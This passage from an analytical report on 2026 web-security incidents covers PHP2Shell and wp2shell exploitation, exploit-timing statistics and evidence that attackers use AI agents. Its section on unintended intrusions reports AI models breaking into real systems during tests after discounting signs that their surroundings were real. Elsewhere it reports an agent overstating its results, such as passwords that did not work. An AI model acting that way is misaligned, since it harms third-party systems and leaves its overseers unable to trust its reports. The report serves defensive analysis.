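| Reliability of the attack | one exploit worked on nearly all vulnerable sites | known attacks mostly needed fitting to the server |
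| First recorded attempt | about 90 minutes after the release | four days before the release |
| Mass exploitation | began the next day | many attempts, but no mass success reported by late October |
| Known harm | several intrusions, no total | at least six successes, plus 24 firewalls |

The 6% figure comes from multiplying WordPress's 41.1% share of all websites by the share of WordPress sites that were vulnerable in the consultant's sample, which was less than 15%. WordPress had already forced its update on many sites when the sample was taken, so the vulnerable share was probably higher before the update.

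On these rough figures, PHP2Shell exposed about eleven times as many sites as wp2shell. An attack that worked on one PHP site in eleven would therefore have threatened as many sites as wp2shell did. The attacks publicly known in October seem to have worked on a far smaller share.

Severity scores did little to show this difference. PHP2Shell scored at least 9.2, while the database flaw in wp2shell scored no more than 7.5. Version 4.0 of the scale, which OffSeq cites for PHP2Shell, accounts for difficulty only through two yes-or-no ratings, one for whether an attack is complex and one for whether it depends on special conditions. A flaw that works on half of all servers can therefore get the same score as one that works on one server in ten thousand.

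A host that can't install every update in one night can better decide which to install first by checking whether a working exploit is public and whether it works unchanged on an ordinary server. In July, a public exploit that did so appeared within a weekend. In October, the public exploits were still unreliable after a week, which gave hosts time to update servers that a simpler attack would have reached before they were updated.

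## Reports of attackers using AI

As in the WordPress and PHP cases, investigators can rarely tell from a victim's logs whether a person, a script or a language model is behind an attack. They learn far more when they obtain the attackers' own files, as several security companies did that autumn. Those files show that some attackers use AI agents, but they reveal little about the danger to small sites, because nearly all the named victims are governments or large companies.

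### How investigators recognise AI

The best evidence is an agent's own log, which records the task, each action and the result. Other evidence gets weaker the further it is from the agent's work:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered agent logs | what the agent did, step by step | the agent may have misjudged its own success |
| A model supplier's account records | what the user asked for and what the model replied | only the supplier can read them |
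| AI tools on an attacker's server | that the attacker could use AI | the attacker may have used the tools for something else |
| The style of a script | that a model may have written it | people write similar code, and attackers can fake a style |
| Speed or volume | that the attack was automated | ordinary scripts are fast too |

Speed is weak evidence of AI use because criminals and spies had fast tools long before they had language models. FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) describes attackers who used automated scanners, large networks of hijacked machines and manual work to steal data from organisations worldwide. The eight flaws it lists date from 2014 to 2023, and attackers don't need a language model to try old exploits on a million servers.

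The style of attackers' code can be better evidence that they used AI. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) examines attacks on government servers that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 observed between October 2025 and April 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Government Linux Servers Targeted With SysGoRAT and Suspected AI-Generated Scripts* (2026), several of the attackers' scripts contained chatty comments explaining the code step by step to whoever had asked for it. Programmers seldom write such comments, so a model probably wrote those scripts.

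But Unit 42 couldn't tell whether a person had copied the scripts from a chatbot or an agent had deployed them itself, so AI may have only helped write the scripts or may have carried out part of the attack. The attackers also planted false signs that they were running an authorised security test, so they could also have faked a model's comments.

Some reports have even less evidence. In *China-nexus actor steals thousands of documents in monthslong exploitation campaign*, Jones (2026) wrote only that researchers "suspect" the hacker used language models to develop custom tools.

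### What model suppliers can see

An AI supplier that investigates a suspicious account can read both the user's instructions and the model's replies. In November 2025 Anthropic used such records to describe a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. The model's reports also overstated its results, for example by listing passwords that didn't work.

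Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Neither case was a mass attack on websites.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also publish reports on misuse. Counting the published cases wouldn't reveal what share of misuse involves websites or content-management systems, because suppliers choose which cases to publish. A spying campaign against banks makes a more interesting report than a hundred users each asking for help with a plugin exploit. Suppliers also can't see what attackers do with competitors' models, or with openly available models that attackers run on their own computers.

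### Sixty-six operations from one server

The best evidence of an attacker using AI agents comes from a server that its operator left open to the internet. *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes how the security company VULONE followed a tip, copied the exposed files and then entered the server, which it says it was authorised to do. The company saved 16.4 gigabytes of data, including logs, task databases and the operator's command history.

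According to these records, one operator ran 66 operations against named organisations between 24 September and 14 October 2026. The targets included Vietnam's defence ministry, Taiwan's parliament, Indonesia's intelligence agency, Air India, the car-rental company Hertz and the bicycle brand Huffy. VULONE counts 48 operations that gained some access. In six of these the agents had full control of a system, in 39 they could run commands with limited rights, and in three they had only planted a backdoor.

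The agents did most of the hands-on work, on a platform built from an open-source framework. The operator presumably chose the targets. The operator also had to keep the platform running and pay for it, and used six subscriptions and 16 other accounts to hold down the cost. VULONE thinks the operator spoke Chinese and was after money. It found no evidence that a state was involved, although "China-linked" in the headline may suggest otherwise.

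A success rate of 48 in 66, or 73%, seems very high. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports on a different group, Vapor Panda, whose agents targeted more than 200 organisations. Investigators confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine, or less than 5%. The two rates measure different things, because VULONE counted from the attacker's own records, which may include access that was trivial or that an agent only believed it had. The count of nine includes only confirmed cases and probably misses some.

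No victim or government agency appears to have confirmed the 48 publicly. Others may be able to check them, because the open directory received requests from 19,307 internet addresses and at least one other party downloaded the same databases. Two other publications provide some indirect support. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes break-ins with the same framework, though not necessarily by the same operator. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) covers reports by two more security companies, CrowdStrike and Kaspersky, on attackers with similar platforms. There is now little doubt that some attackers use agents for real intrusions, although VULONE's exact numbers remain uncertain.

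VULONE's figures also give a rough idea of the price. It estimates that the platform used 36.7 billion tokens, or about 556 million per operation. That is more than twice what TrendAI and CHT Security used for their whole search of WordPress plugins. The token prices from two of the plugin searches give a range for the cost:

| Price per million tokens | Per operation | Per operation that gained access |
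|---|---|---|
| $0.86 (as in *Plug 'n' Pray*) | about $480 | about $660 |
| $27 (as in the TrendAI search) | about $15,000 | about $21,000 |

The operator probably paid less by using subscriptions, but the token estimate may cover only 12 days of a three-week campaign. Even $480 would be a lot to spend on a site useful only for showing spam to a few hundred visitors. However, a choir's website is an easier target than a ministry or an airline, so an agent might need far fewer tokens to attack it.

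### AI tools on an attackers' machine

Dream reported a series of firewall attacks in October, with much better evidence of the break-ins than of AI's part in them. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes target lists, attack logs and about 40 scripts that the company recovered from a suspected Chinese group. The compromised servers were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two or three of them, depending on the account, belonged to an organisation connected with the US government.

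The attackers had installed Claude Code and an AI-powered attack tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Many programmers also have Claude Code installed, so its presence doesn't show what the attackers did with it. Dream says it has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit or the scripts. Based on the scripts' structure, comments and consistency, it suspects that AI helped, but it doesn't think the operation was fully autonomous.

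A person seems to have chosen which victims to pursue further. On 22 of the 24 firewalls in Greig's count, the attackers only left a backdoor for later. Kfir Fleischer, who leads cyber research at Dream, said the attackers had targeted every suitable firewall in the four countries, noticed that two of the machines they had broken into were government-related, and then prepared a custom attack on those two. An AI agent could in principle have picked them out, but Dream recovered no record of this.

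Outside confirmation of Dream's report soon followed. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks warned on 28 October of attacks on its products. Dream had not named the firewall maker, but The Hacker News connected the two reports because of their timing and because other makers had reported no such attacks. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, reports that by 30 October Palo Alto Networks had confirmed that a suspected state-linked group was attacking a small number of its customers' firewalls.

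None of this confirms that AI was important. Jones still calls the campaign "AI-enabled", and a month later Arghire (2026) calls the attacks "AI-assisted" in *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*. Dream also used "AI-assisted", but acknowledged alongside it what it couldn't prove. Anyone who read only the later summaries would reasonably assume that someone had established AI's role.

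### A suspected North Korean operator

CYFIRMA said that the suspected North Korean group scanning for PHP2Shell was also using AI. AI helped the group choose which attack code to use, according to the Korean news report *北 연계 추정 해킹세력, 전 세계 ‘PHP’ 취약점 겨냥* (이, 2026). The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) lists the group's 216 targets as servers of governments, banks, airports, manufacturers, logistics companies and online payment platforms.

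If that is right, AI played a fairly small part. A model could have sorted through the many unreliable PHP2Shell exploits faster than a person. People seem to have done the planning, which they coordinated in a closed online channel. CYFIRMA identified them partly from two names used there that it had previously linked to the North Korean hacking group Lazarus.

CYFIRMA's claim about AI presumably also comes from that channel. Messages between attackers can be revealing, but attackers also boast, and one who mentions AI may only have asked a chatbot a single question.

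According to 안 (2026), in *北 해킹조직, PHP 취약점 노려 공격 준비 정황*, CYFIRMA had high confidence that the group was planning attacks but only moderate confidence in the link with Lazarus. Nobody had confirmed a break-in by 24 October. CYFIRMA had also seen 17 other addresses that seemed to be used for attempted attacks, but found no direct connection to North Korean hackers. The case is therefore evidence of preparation rather than of successful attacks, and AI's contribution to it is uncertain.

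### A claim withdrawn within two days

Unit 42's retracted claim about a European government agency was also the most striking early report on AI and PHP2Shell. According to the original account in Unit 42's *Threat Brief* (2026), quoted by The Hacker News, the attackers reached password data and login secrets within two hours of getting in. Unit 42 believed the attackers were using an AI agent, mainly because their commands labelled their output in a way that a model could easily read.

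On 25 October, Unit 42 withdrew the inferred link to PHP2Shell. A spokesperson said researchers had seen an attack involving a vulnerable PHP application and assumed it exploited the new flaws.

Despite the correction, the break-in did happen, and Unit 42 did not withdraw its view that an agent had carried out the later steps. That view is less certain than it sounds, because administrators also label the output of their scripts so that other programs can read it. But the story had been so alarming because the claims together seemed to show AI agents already following up on the most talked-about flaw of the year.

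The mistake is understandable because researchers were looking for the first victims of PHP2Shell and found a hacked server with vulnerable PHP software two days after the emergency release. Otherwise, they might have considered stolen passwords or an older flaw first.

The withdrawn version continued to circulate. *PHP2Shell Hits Government Network with AI Post-Exploit Tools* (Delgado, 2026) presented the case as a "confirmed" compromise on 26 October, the day after the retraction. The Hacker News put the correction at the top of its story, but the summary it supplied to search engines and social media still described the agency as a victim of PHP2Shell.

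The general fear behind the claim turned out to be justified. On the day of the retraction, Dream found evidence that attackers had used PHP2Shell against Palo Alto Networks' own firewalls, including some connected with the US government, so the retraction did not show that governments were safe. Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that by 27 October the security industry was under growing scrutiny because the threats it had warned of had been slow to appear. In the first days after a disclosure, claims about how attackers got in deserve less trust than claims that a break-in happened.

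### Good evidence of AI, or good evidence of an attack

None of these cases has both strong evidence of AI use and outside confirmation of the attack:

| Case | Best evidence of AI use | Outside confirmation of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| VULONE, 66 operations | agent platform's logs and task databases | none known |
| Dream, 25 servers | AI tools on the attackers' machine | yes, from the firewall maker |
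| CYFIRMA, 216 targets | probably the attackers' own messages | no break-in confirmed |
| Unit 42, European agency | style of the commands | none known |
| Porat and Fakterman, government servers | notes left in scripts | none known |

This is partly because different people hold the evidence. The victim or the maker of its equipment can confirm a break-in but sees only what arrives from outside. The agent's logs are on the attacker's side, and whoever recovers them may never hear from the victims. Companies that sell protection against AI attacks also have a commercial reason to emphasise AI, and victims have good reasons to keep quiet. A case would be much stronger if a victim compared its records with the agent's logs and found the same actions at the same times in both.

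### Intrusions that nobody intended

Several intrusions in 2026 had no human attacker. In July, OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four more intrusions, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did.

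In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident completely unacceptable.

These cases are unusually good evidence that AI agents can break into real systems without a person directing the attack, because the companies that run the models can examine their own records and have little to gain from admitting these break-ins. The cases can't show how often criminals use AI.

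These cases also matter for small sites because an agent that mistakes a real site for part of an exercise isn't choosing targets for profit, as a criminal would, so having nothing worth stealing is no protection. If a national government can take about three months to learn of an intrusion, a village club might never learn of one unless the company responsible traced the site and wrote to its owner. None of the victims named in these cases is a small site, but owners of small sites would also be the least likely to notice an attack.

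### Where the small sites are

Hardly any of the published cases involve a small site. Dream's victims were firewalls, and CYFIRMA's targets were mostly large institutions. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that helped an attacker break into a large company's network within hours. In December, Chen reconstructed an operation against a Vietnamese government server (*Countering AI with AI*, 2026). The case closest to ordinary website crime is still that of CyberXero, which sells access to hacked sites. VULONE's operator also attacked some retailers, but they were established brands.

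One explanation is that attackers with agents leave small sites alone because each operation costs hundreds of dollars, which makes more sense to spend on an airline or a ministry. Small sites would then face only cheap scripts, which can exploit a flaw like wp2shell but not one that needs a tailored exploit. This fits the PHP2Shell attacks. Arghire (2026) reported on 30 October, in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, that attackers had compromised firewalls but no WordPress site, although more than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected.

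The other explanation is that nobody investigates small sites. A ministry that suspects an intrusion can have specialists investigate for weeks, but a bakery restores a backup or asks its host to delete the malware, which also destroys the evidence. Security companies also choose which cases to write about. GreyNoise's *Open Season on Kapibala* describes an internet address that attackers had been using since early June 2026 against many kinds of technology. It details only a few of the "more notable intrusions", including the theft of over 18,000 records from a Western government through its WordPress software. If the same address had also attacked a few hundred small businesses, GreyNoise would probably not have highlighted them.

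This kind of selection can make the investigated cases very different from the full set of attacks. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents break into 10,000 small sites and 50 government systems in a year. If specialists investigate one in 10,000 of the small sites and half of the government systems, they will look at one small site and 25 government systems. Government systems would make up 96% of the investigated cases but 0.5% of all the break-ins.

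The two explanations probably apply to different uses of AI. An agent that works on one target for hours is expensive, leaves many traces and suits a valuable victim, so small sites may well be missing from the reports because attackers rarely use such agents on them. The greater worry for small sites is a model that writes an exploit once, for a script that then runs against thousands of sites. The model leaves no trace on any of them. Each owner would see only an ordinary scripted request, and even a thorough investigation of a hacked site would usually miss the use of AI.

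Better evidence would have to come from people who can see many small sites at once or can see what attackers do. A hosting company could investigate a random sample of its customers' hacked sites, including those where nobody reported a problem. Model suppliers could publish how many accounts they close for hacking and how many of those were used to work on website software.

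## Attack counts and the time between disclosure and attack

Companies that sell website firewalls monitor millions of sites, including many small ones that incident investigators rarely examine. But the companies record requests and dates, which seldom show whether an attack succeeded.

### Where the numbers come from

Nearly all published attack figures come from one of these records:

| Record | What an entry means | What it leaves out |
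|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked by a firewall | someone sent a request resembling a known attack | whether it would have worked, and sites without that firewall |
| Honeypot logs | someone tried the attack on a decoy | attackers who choose their targets, and software that no decoy runs |
| Lists of exploited flaws | someone reported at least one real attack | how many sites were attacked, and attacks that nobody noticed |

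The largest attack counts are counts of blocked requests. The Hacker News' *WordPress RCE Flaw Draws Nearly 63,000 Attack Attempts in Just 24 Hours* (2026) reports how many attempts to exploit the October flaw in WordPress's update process Wordfence blocked in a day. In early 2026, Wordfence's firewall was stopping or logging about 101 million exploit and probing requests a day, so 63,000 is about 0.06% of that daily volume. This comparison probably understates the attack, because users of Wordfence's free version get new firewall rules 30 days late and would not yet have been counted.

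Honeypots cover only some of the software that attackers target. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws for which the first evidence of an attack emerged between January and June. The company's own honeypots, which are real vulnerable servers, recorded attacks on 61 of them, and it relied on other organisations for evidence of the rest.

The best-known list of exploited flaws is CISA's catalogue. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that CISA added 245 flaws in 2025, while VulnCheck added 884 to its own list, and that most of CISA's are in products common across the US government. Only 12 of the 61 flaws that attackers tried on VulnCheck's decoys in early 2026 were in CISA's catalogue. A flaw in a plugin used mainly by village clubs would probably never be added, even if many clubs lost their sites because of it.

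Wordfence and Patchstack sell protection and VulnCheck sells information about exploits, so unlike CISA, they have a commercial reason to put their most alarming count in the headline.

### GutenKit and Hunk Companion

In October 2025 attackers began a new wave of attacks on two WordPress plugins, GutenKit and Hunk Companion, using flaws that had been public for about a year. Wordfence's *Mass Exploit Campaign Targeting Arbitrary Plugin Installation Vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that neither plugin checked for permission before installing another plugin, so a stranger could add a malicious one and take over the site. Both flaws scored 9.8 for severity, and fixed versions of both plugins were already available when the wave began.

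Wordfence reported that it had blocked over 8,755,000 exploit attempts. That total goes back to the release of its firewall rules in autumn 2024 and includes several earlier waves, so the October wave was smaller. GutenKit had over 40,000 active installations and Hunk Companion over 8,000, or about 48,000 together:

8,755,000 ÷ 48,000 ≈ 182 attempts per installation

The total includes only attempts that Wordfence blocked, so it doesn't measure how many sites were compromised. Wordfence could not count any successful attacks, which would have happened on sites without the firewall rule.

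A typical GutenKit site may not have received 182 attempts, because attackers often send requests without checking whether a site has the plugin. If they had spread all the attempts evenly over the roughly five million sites that use Wordfence, each site would have received fewer than two in a year.

The volume of requests doesn't follow the number of possible victims either. GutenKit had five times as many installations as Hunk Companion, but the ten busiest addresses attacking Hunk Companion sent about 2.3 million requests, three times as many as the ten busiest attacking GutenKit. In the first quarter of 2026, the Hunk Companion flaw was still among the ten that attackers tried most often, and Wordfence blocked 2.6 million requests targeting it, or about 325 per installation.

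The campaign also shows that mass exploitation doesn't need AI. Wordfence reports no sign of AI, and a model would have helped the attackers little, because the flaws were public and simple and the same request worked on any site that still had them.

Attackers still exploit old flaws because some sites still run old versions of software. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) lists the ten flaws that attackers tried most often in 2025 on customers' sites that were still vulnerable. Only four of the ten had been published that year.

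### How many flaws, and of what kinds

Wordfence counted 2,738 newly published WordPress flaws in its quarterly report for January to March 2026, or about 211 a week, 23.7% more than in the previous quarter. It added 311 in one week of July (Wordfence, 2026). WPVulnerability, which counts flaws separately, recorded 2,193 new ones in October, its busiest month on record.

Counts for recent months tend to be too low. By 21 November, Casares had counted 1,908 flaws for October. Ten days later, the same database had 285 more, because its sources had published older notices and added missing dates.

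The number of new flaws rose by 23.7% in the first quarter, while the number of requests that Wordfence's firewall blocked or logged fell by 0.3%. Seasonal changes may hide some growth in attacks, however. Monarx, a malware-detection company that worked with Patchstack, saw malicious uploads nearly triple in November and December 2025, which would make the last quarter of that year a high baseline.

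Wordfence's scanner found malware on about 474,000 sites in the first quarter, which is the closest thing to a count of compromises. The report's summary puts the increase from the previous quarter at 1.4%, but another part of the report puts it at 100%. If Wordfence scans five million sites, almost one in ten had malware. The figure doesn't show when or how the malware got there, and it may include leftovers from old infections.

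The next table leaves out missing authorisation, the largest class, and combines Wordfence's counts for seven other common classes with WPVulnerability's severity ratings:

| Class | What it lets an attacker do | New flaws, early 2026 | Critical or high, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | run code in a visitor's browser | 736 | 28% |
| File inclusion | make the site load a file it should not | 349 | 97% |
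| SQL injection | insert commands into database queries | 147 | 80% |
| Cross-site request forgery | send a request in a logged-in user's name | 129 | 29% |
| Deserialisation | slip harmful objects into the program | 106 | 94% |
| Information exposure | read private data | 84 | 21% |
| Path traversal | reach files outside the intended folder | 58 | 65% |

Missing authorisation and cross-site scripting made up 54% of all new flaws. Attackers favoured a somewhat different mix. In Patchstack's data for 2025, they most often exploited broken access control, a broad category that includes missing authorisation. These attacks are hard to filter because the requests look like normal use of the site.

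### What the five hours measure

Patchstack's median of five hours is the most quoted figure on the speed of attacks on WordPress, but people often repeat it without its definition. It is the time from when Patchstack sends out a protection rule for a flaw, which it does at disclosure, to the first exploit attempt on a customer's site that has the flaw. The sample is a group of heavily attacked flaws that account for about 95% of the exploitation Patchstack observed for flaws published in 2025.

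The five hours is also a weighted median, so a flaw counts for more if attackers used it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Patchstack recorded these attacks on five flaws:

| Flaw | First attempt after | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 hours | 600 |
| B | 1 day | 100 |
| C | 3 days | 100 |
| D | 10 days | 100 |
| E | 30 days | 100 |

The ordinary median, which describes a typical flaw in the sample, is three days, because two flaws were attacked sooner than C and two later. Flaw A alone received 600 of the 1,000 attempts, so the weighted median, which describes the flaw behind a typical attack, is five hours.

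In Patchstack's unweighted figures, attackers exploited about half of high-impact flaws within 24 hours. Patchstack's stated results are the five-hour and 24-hour figures. Some articles also attribute to the same report an average of under 72 hours for critical plugin flaws, but neither stated result is an average of that kind.

The report calls the five hours the time to "mass exploitation", but explains it as the time to a first attempt. The difference can matter to a site owner, since mass exploitation of wp2shell began only the day after the first attempts. Patchstack also sells the kind of protection it recommends, which is automated and works in under five hours.

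The owner of a school's website can reasonably use the five-hour figure to plan for a flaw that is already making news, but it is far too pessimistic for the average plugin flaw, which attackers may never use.

### Slower clocks and negative ones

Other organisations get very different results because they measure different flaws. VulnCheck measures from the publication of a CVE to the first evidence of an attack, and it includes old flaws that attackers have only just started to use. Its median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The full distribution shows where the change came from:

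| Time from CVE to first evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day, or before publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 12.6% | 11.1% |

The median time from disclosure to attack fell from 120 to 80 days, mainly because flaws more than two years old made up less of the total. The share of flaws attacked within a month hardly changed, at 38.0% in 2025 and 38.6% in 2026, so the lower median is weak evidence that attackers moved faster in the first days after a disclosure.

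The top row has no clear trend either, since the share for 2024 was 23.6%. It also mixes true zero-days with flaws that only looked new. Garrity says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that a CVE's date is an imperfect substitute for the date when people could first learn of the flaw.

Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins, has the longest series of figures for mean time to exploit. Information Security Buzz reports 63 days in 2018 and 2019, then 44, then 32, and five in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* continues the series with −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before a patch was available.

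A mean can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit four flaws five days after their patches and a fifth 60 days before its patch, the mean is −8 days, while the median is five days after the patch. Mandiant's cases also differ greatly from attacks on small websites. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) presents the mean of −7 days alongside cases of spies breaking into companies' routers and remote-access systems, and these spies have strong reasons to keep a flaw secret.

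The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from the security company Rapid7 reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 in 2025. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. Because these intervals end when CISA lists a flaw, faster listing would shorten them even if attackers' behaviour did not change.

Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's figure is lower, at 39% within a month, probably largely because it includes very old flaws. A real speed-up over the summer could explain a much smaller part of the gap.

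### Whether AI shortened the interval

Most of the fall in Mandiant's series happened too early for AI to explain it, so attackers must have found other ways to get faster. The mean dropped by 58 days between 2018 and 2023, and by only another 12 days by 2025. As late as 2024, only one of the ten models that Fang and colleagues tested could exploit known flaws.

Growth in disclosures can also make attacks look faster. When more flaws become public, new flaws make up a larger share of those available to attackers, and the median age at first attack falls even if nobody attacks any particular flaw sooner. VulnCheck links the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan (another WordPress security service), which began assigning many more CVEs to WordPress plugins. An attack on a plugin flaw without a CVE would have been missing from VulnCheck's list.

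Better sensors have a similar effect, because the time to exploit is measured to the first observed attack. If an attacker tries 10,000 randomly chosen sites out of 100 million every hour, a company with sensors on 100 sites would wait about 100 hours on average to see the first attempt. A company with sensors on 10,000 sites would see the same attacker after about one hour.

VulnCheck's sensors improved in this period. It began using CrowdSec's data in 2025 and added attacks on its own decoys that October. In the first half of 2026, CrowdSec and VulnCheck's own staff were the first to report 101 of the 495 exploited flaws. Patchstack was first to report another 70, more than any other single source.

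Public exploits have also increased. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed over 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025, a rise of almost 40% in the monthly rate. But many of the files contain no working attack, and the most common reason for rejecting one is that it has no exploit code. AI also wrote some of this material, and criminals who copy an AI-written exploit benefit from AI without using it themselves. The growth in public exploits and the growth in AI use are therefore not fully separate explanations.

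The evidence that AI has sped up discovery is much stronger. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's findings that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026 and that half of AI-discovered flaws lead to remote code execution. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites figures from Talos, Cisco's security research group, showing that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to CISA's catalogue rose 37%. By Talos's figures, a newly published flaw was about a third less likely to end up in the catalogue than a year earlier.

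Researchers disagree about how much AI has affected the exploitation of software flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. VulnCheck calls the impact so far "real but modest" and thinks people have overhyped it. Its best evidence is that the number of new flaws attackers used within 31 days of publication has barely changed, although many more flaws were available. Attackers used roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, and the comparable counts were 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

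By VulnCheck's count, attackers had used roughly 1% of AI-discovered flaws, close to the 1.4% for all flaws. This comparison doesn't measure how often attackers use AI, since a criminal can use AI to attack a flaw that a person found.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. VulnCheck's data end in June, before wp2shell and the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, while Google published at the end of September. Rapid7 identified AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). That figure probably excludes incidents in which AI was used only to write the exploit.

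The series show that attackers were already fast by 2023 and that AI has greatly increased the supply of known flaws. They don't show that AI had shortened the time to exploit by mid-2026. A later effect is quite possible, but three months of data would be too little to separate it from the other explanations.

### Signs that would point to AI

More attacks on rarely installed plugins would be a good sign of AI use, because exploits that take less effort to write make small targets more worthwhile. To test this, someone would have to sort attacked flaws by number of installations and compare several years. Wordfence publishes installation numbers for newly disclosed flaws and request counts for the ten flaws attackers try most, but it does not publish the two together, and no one else seems to either.

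Any such study would need a baseline from before capable agents existed, because attacks on small plugins are not new. The Hunk Companion plugin had only 8,000 installations and still drew millions of requests. Attacks on many small plugins with no published exploit would be evidence of a change.

Exploits with no public precursor would be harder to explain as copies. Google's count of the zero-days that attackers use is a partial measure of these. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and describe the numbers as stabilising. The count covers all kinds of software, and nearly half of the 2025 cases were in products for businesses, so it would probably miss a wave of attacks on obscure plugins. It also ends before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

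Attackers have long been able to exploit a simple one-day, such as a missing permission check, within hours of reading the fix. If models now do the hard part of working out an exploit, attacks on complicated one-days should start to come almost as quickly. Patchstack could check this, because it records when it sent out each rule and when the first attempt arrived, but it hasn't published those dates by the difficulty of the flaw.

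## Maintainers' records of reports, false alarms and fixes

Software maintainers usually hear about a flaw before the public does. They also have to check many reports of flaws that don't exist. Their records cover this unseen work, which has grown much faster than the number of published flaws.

### Fifteen times as many reports

On 28 August 2026 WordPress launched a Core Security Initiative to cope with the rising number of vulnerability reports. Eatransform's *WordPressへの脆弱性報告が1年で15倍に* (2026), a blog post by a small Japanese web firm, puts the rise at fifteenfold in a year. WordPress' announcement, *The Core Security Initiative*, gives no base number and mentions only a "substantial increase" over the past year, much of which it attributes to better AI models.

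WordPress published the numbers two months later, on 29 October. Its programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, had received 20 to 30 reports a month for about a decade. In July 2026 it received 450, 15 times the upper end of that range, which may be the source of the fifteenfold figure. In August it received 773, or 26 to 39 times the old rate.

Most of the rise came suddenly. The programme's page showed 2,306 reports for the 90 days to late October, roughly August's rate. WordPress counts more than 3,000 for the whole year, so the first six months probably brought only a few hundred. wp2shell also came in July, and news that a $25 search had found a critical flaw in WordPress core must have encouraged many people to look for another. Better models may therefore explain only part of the jump.

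### What the initiative has done

The initiative has three parts: faster releases, a smaller backlog and AI searches for flaws that nobody has reported.

Security releases are slow partly because WordPress developers have to adapt each fix to as many as 25 versions, going back to 4.7. They used to run scripts by hand for each version. By late October, 73% of the 109 steps in a security release were at least partly automated. WordPress deliberately keeps other steps slow. Only a small group can package a release, which makes it harder for an attacker to slip malicious code into an update that goes to millions of sites.

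WordPress says that its seven security releases since mid-July closed more than 50 critical or high-severity flaws, but its release notes list only 46 fixes, some of them minor. A single listed fix may have closed several flaws. Casares counted 84 core flaws in 2026 by 21 November, compared with 18 in 2025, so the increase is large however the flaws are counted.

The team has also closed nearly 3,000 reports this year and cut the queue of unexamined ones from 359 to fewer than 100. Confirmed flaws leave this queue before anyone repairs them, so its length doesn't show how many remain unfixed. On 1 September, WordPress narrowed the range of reports it accepts. For most software other than the core, it now generally rejects reports of attacks that require an account only an administrator can grant, unless the harm is severe.

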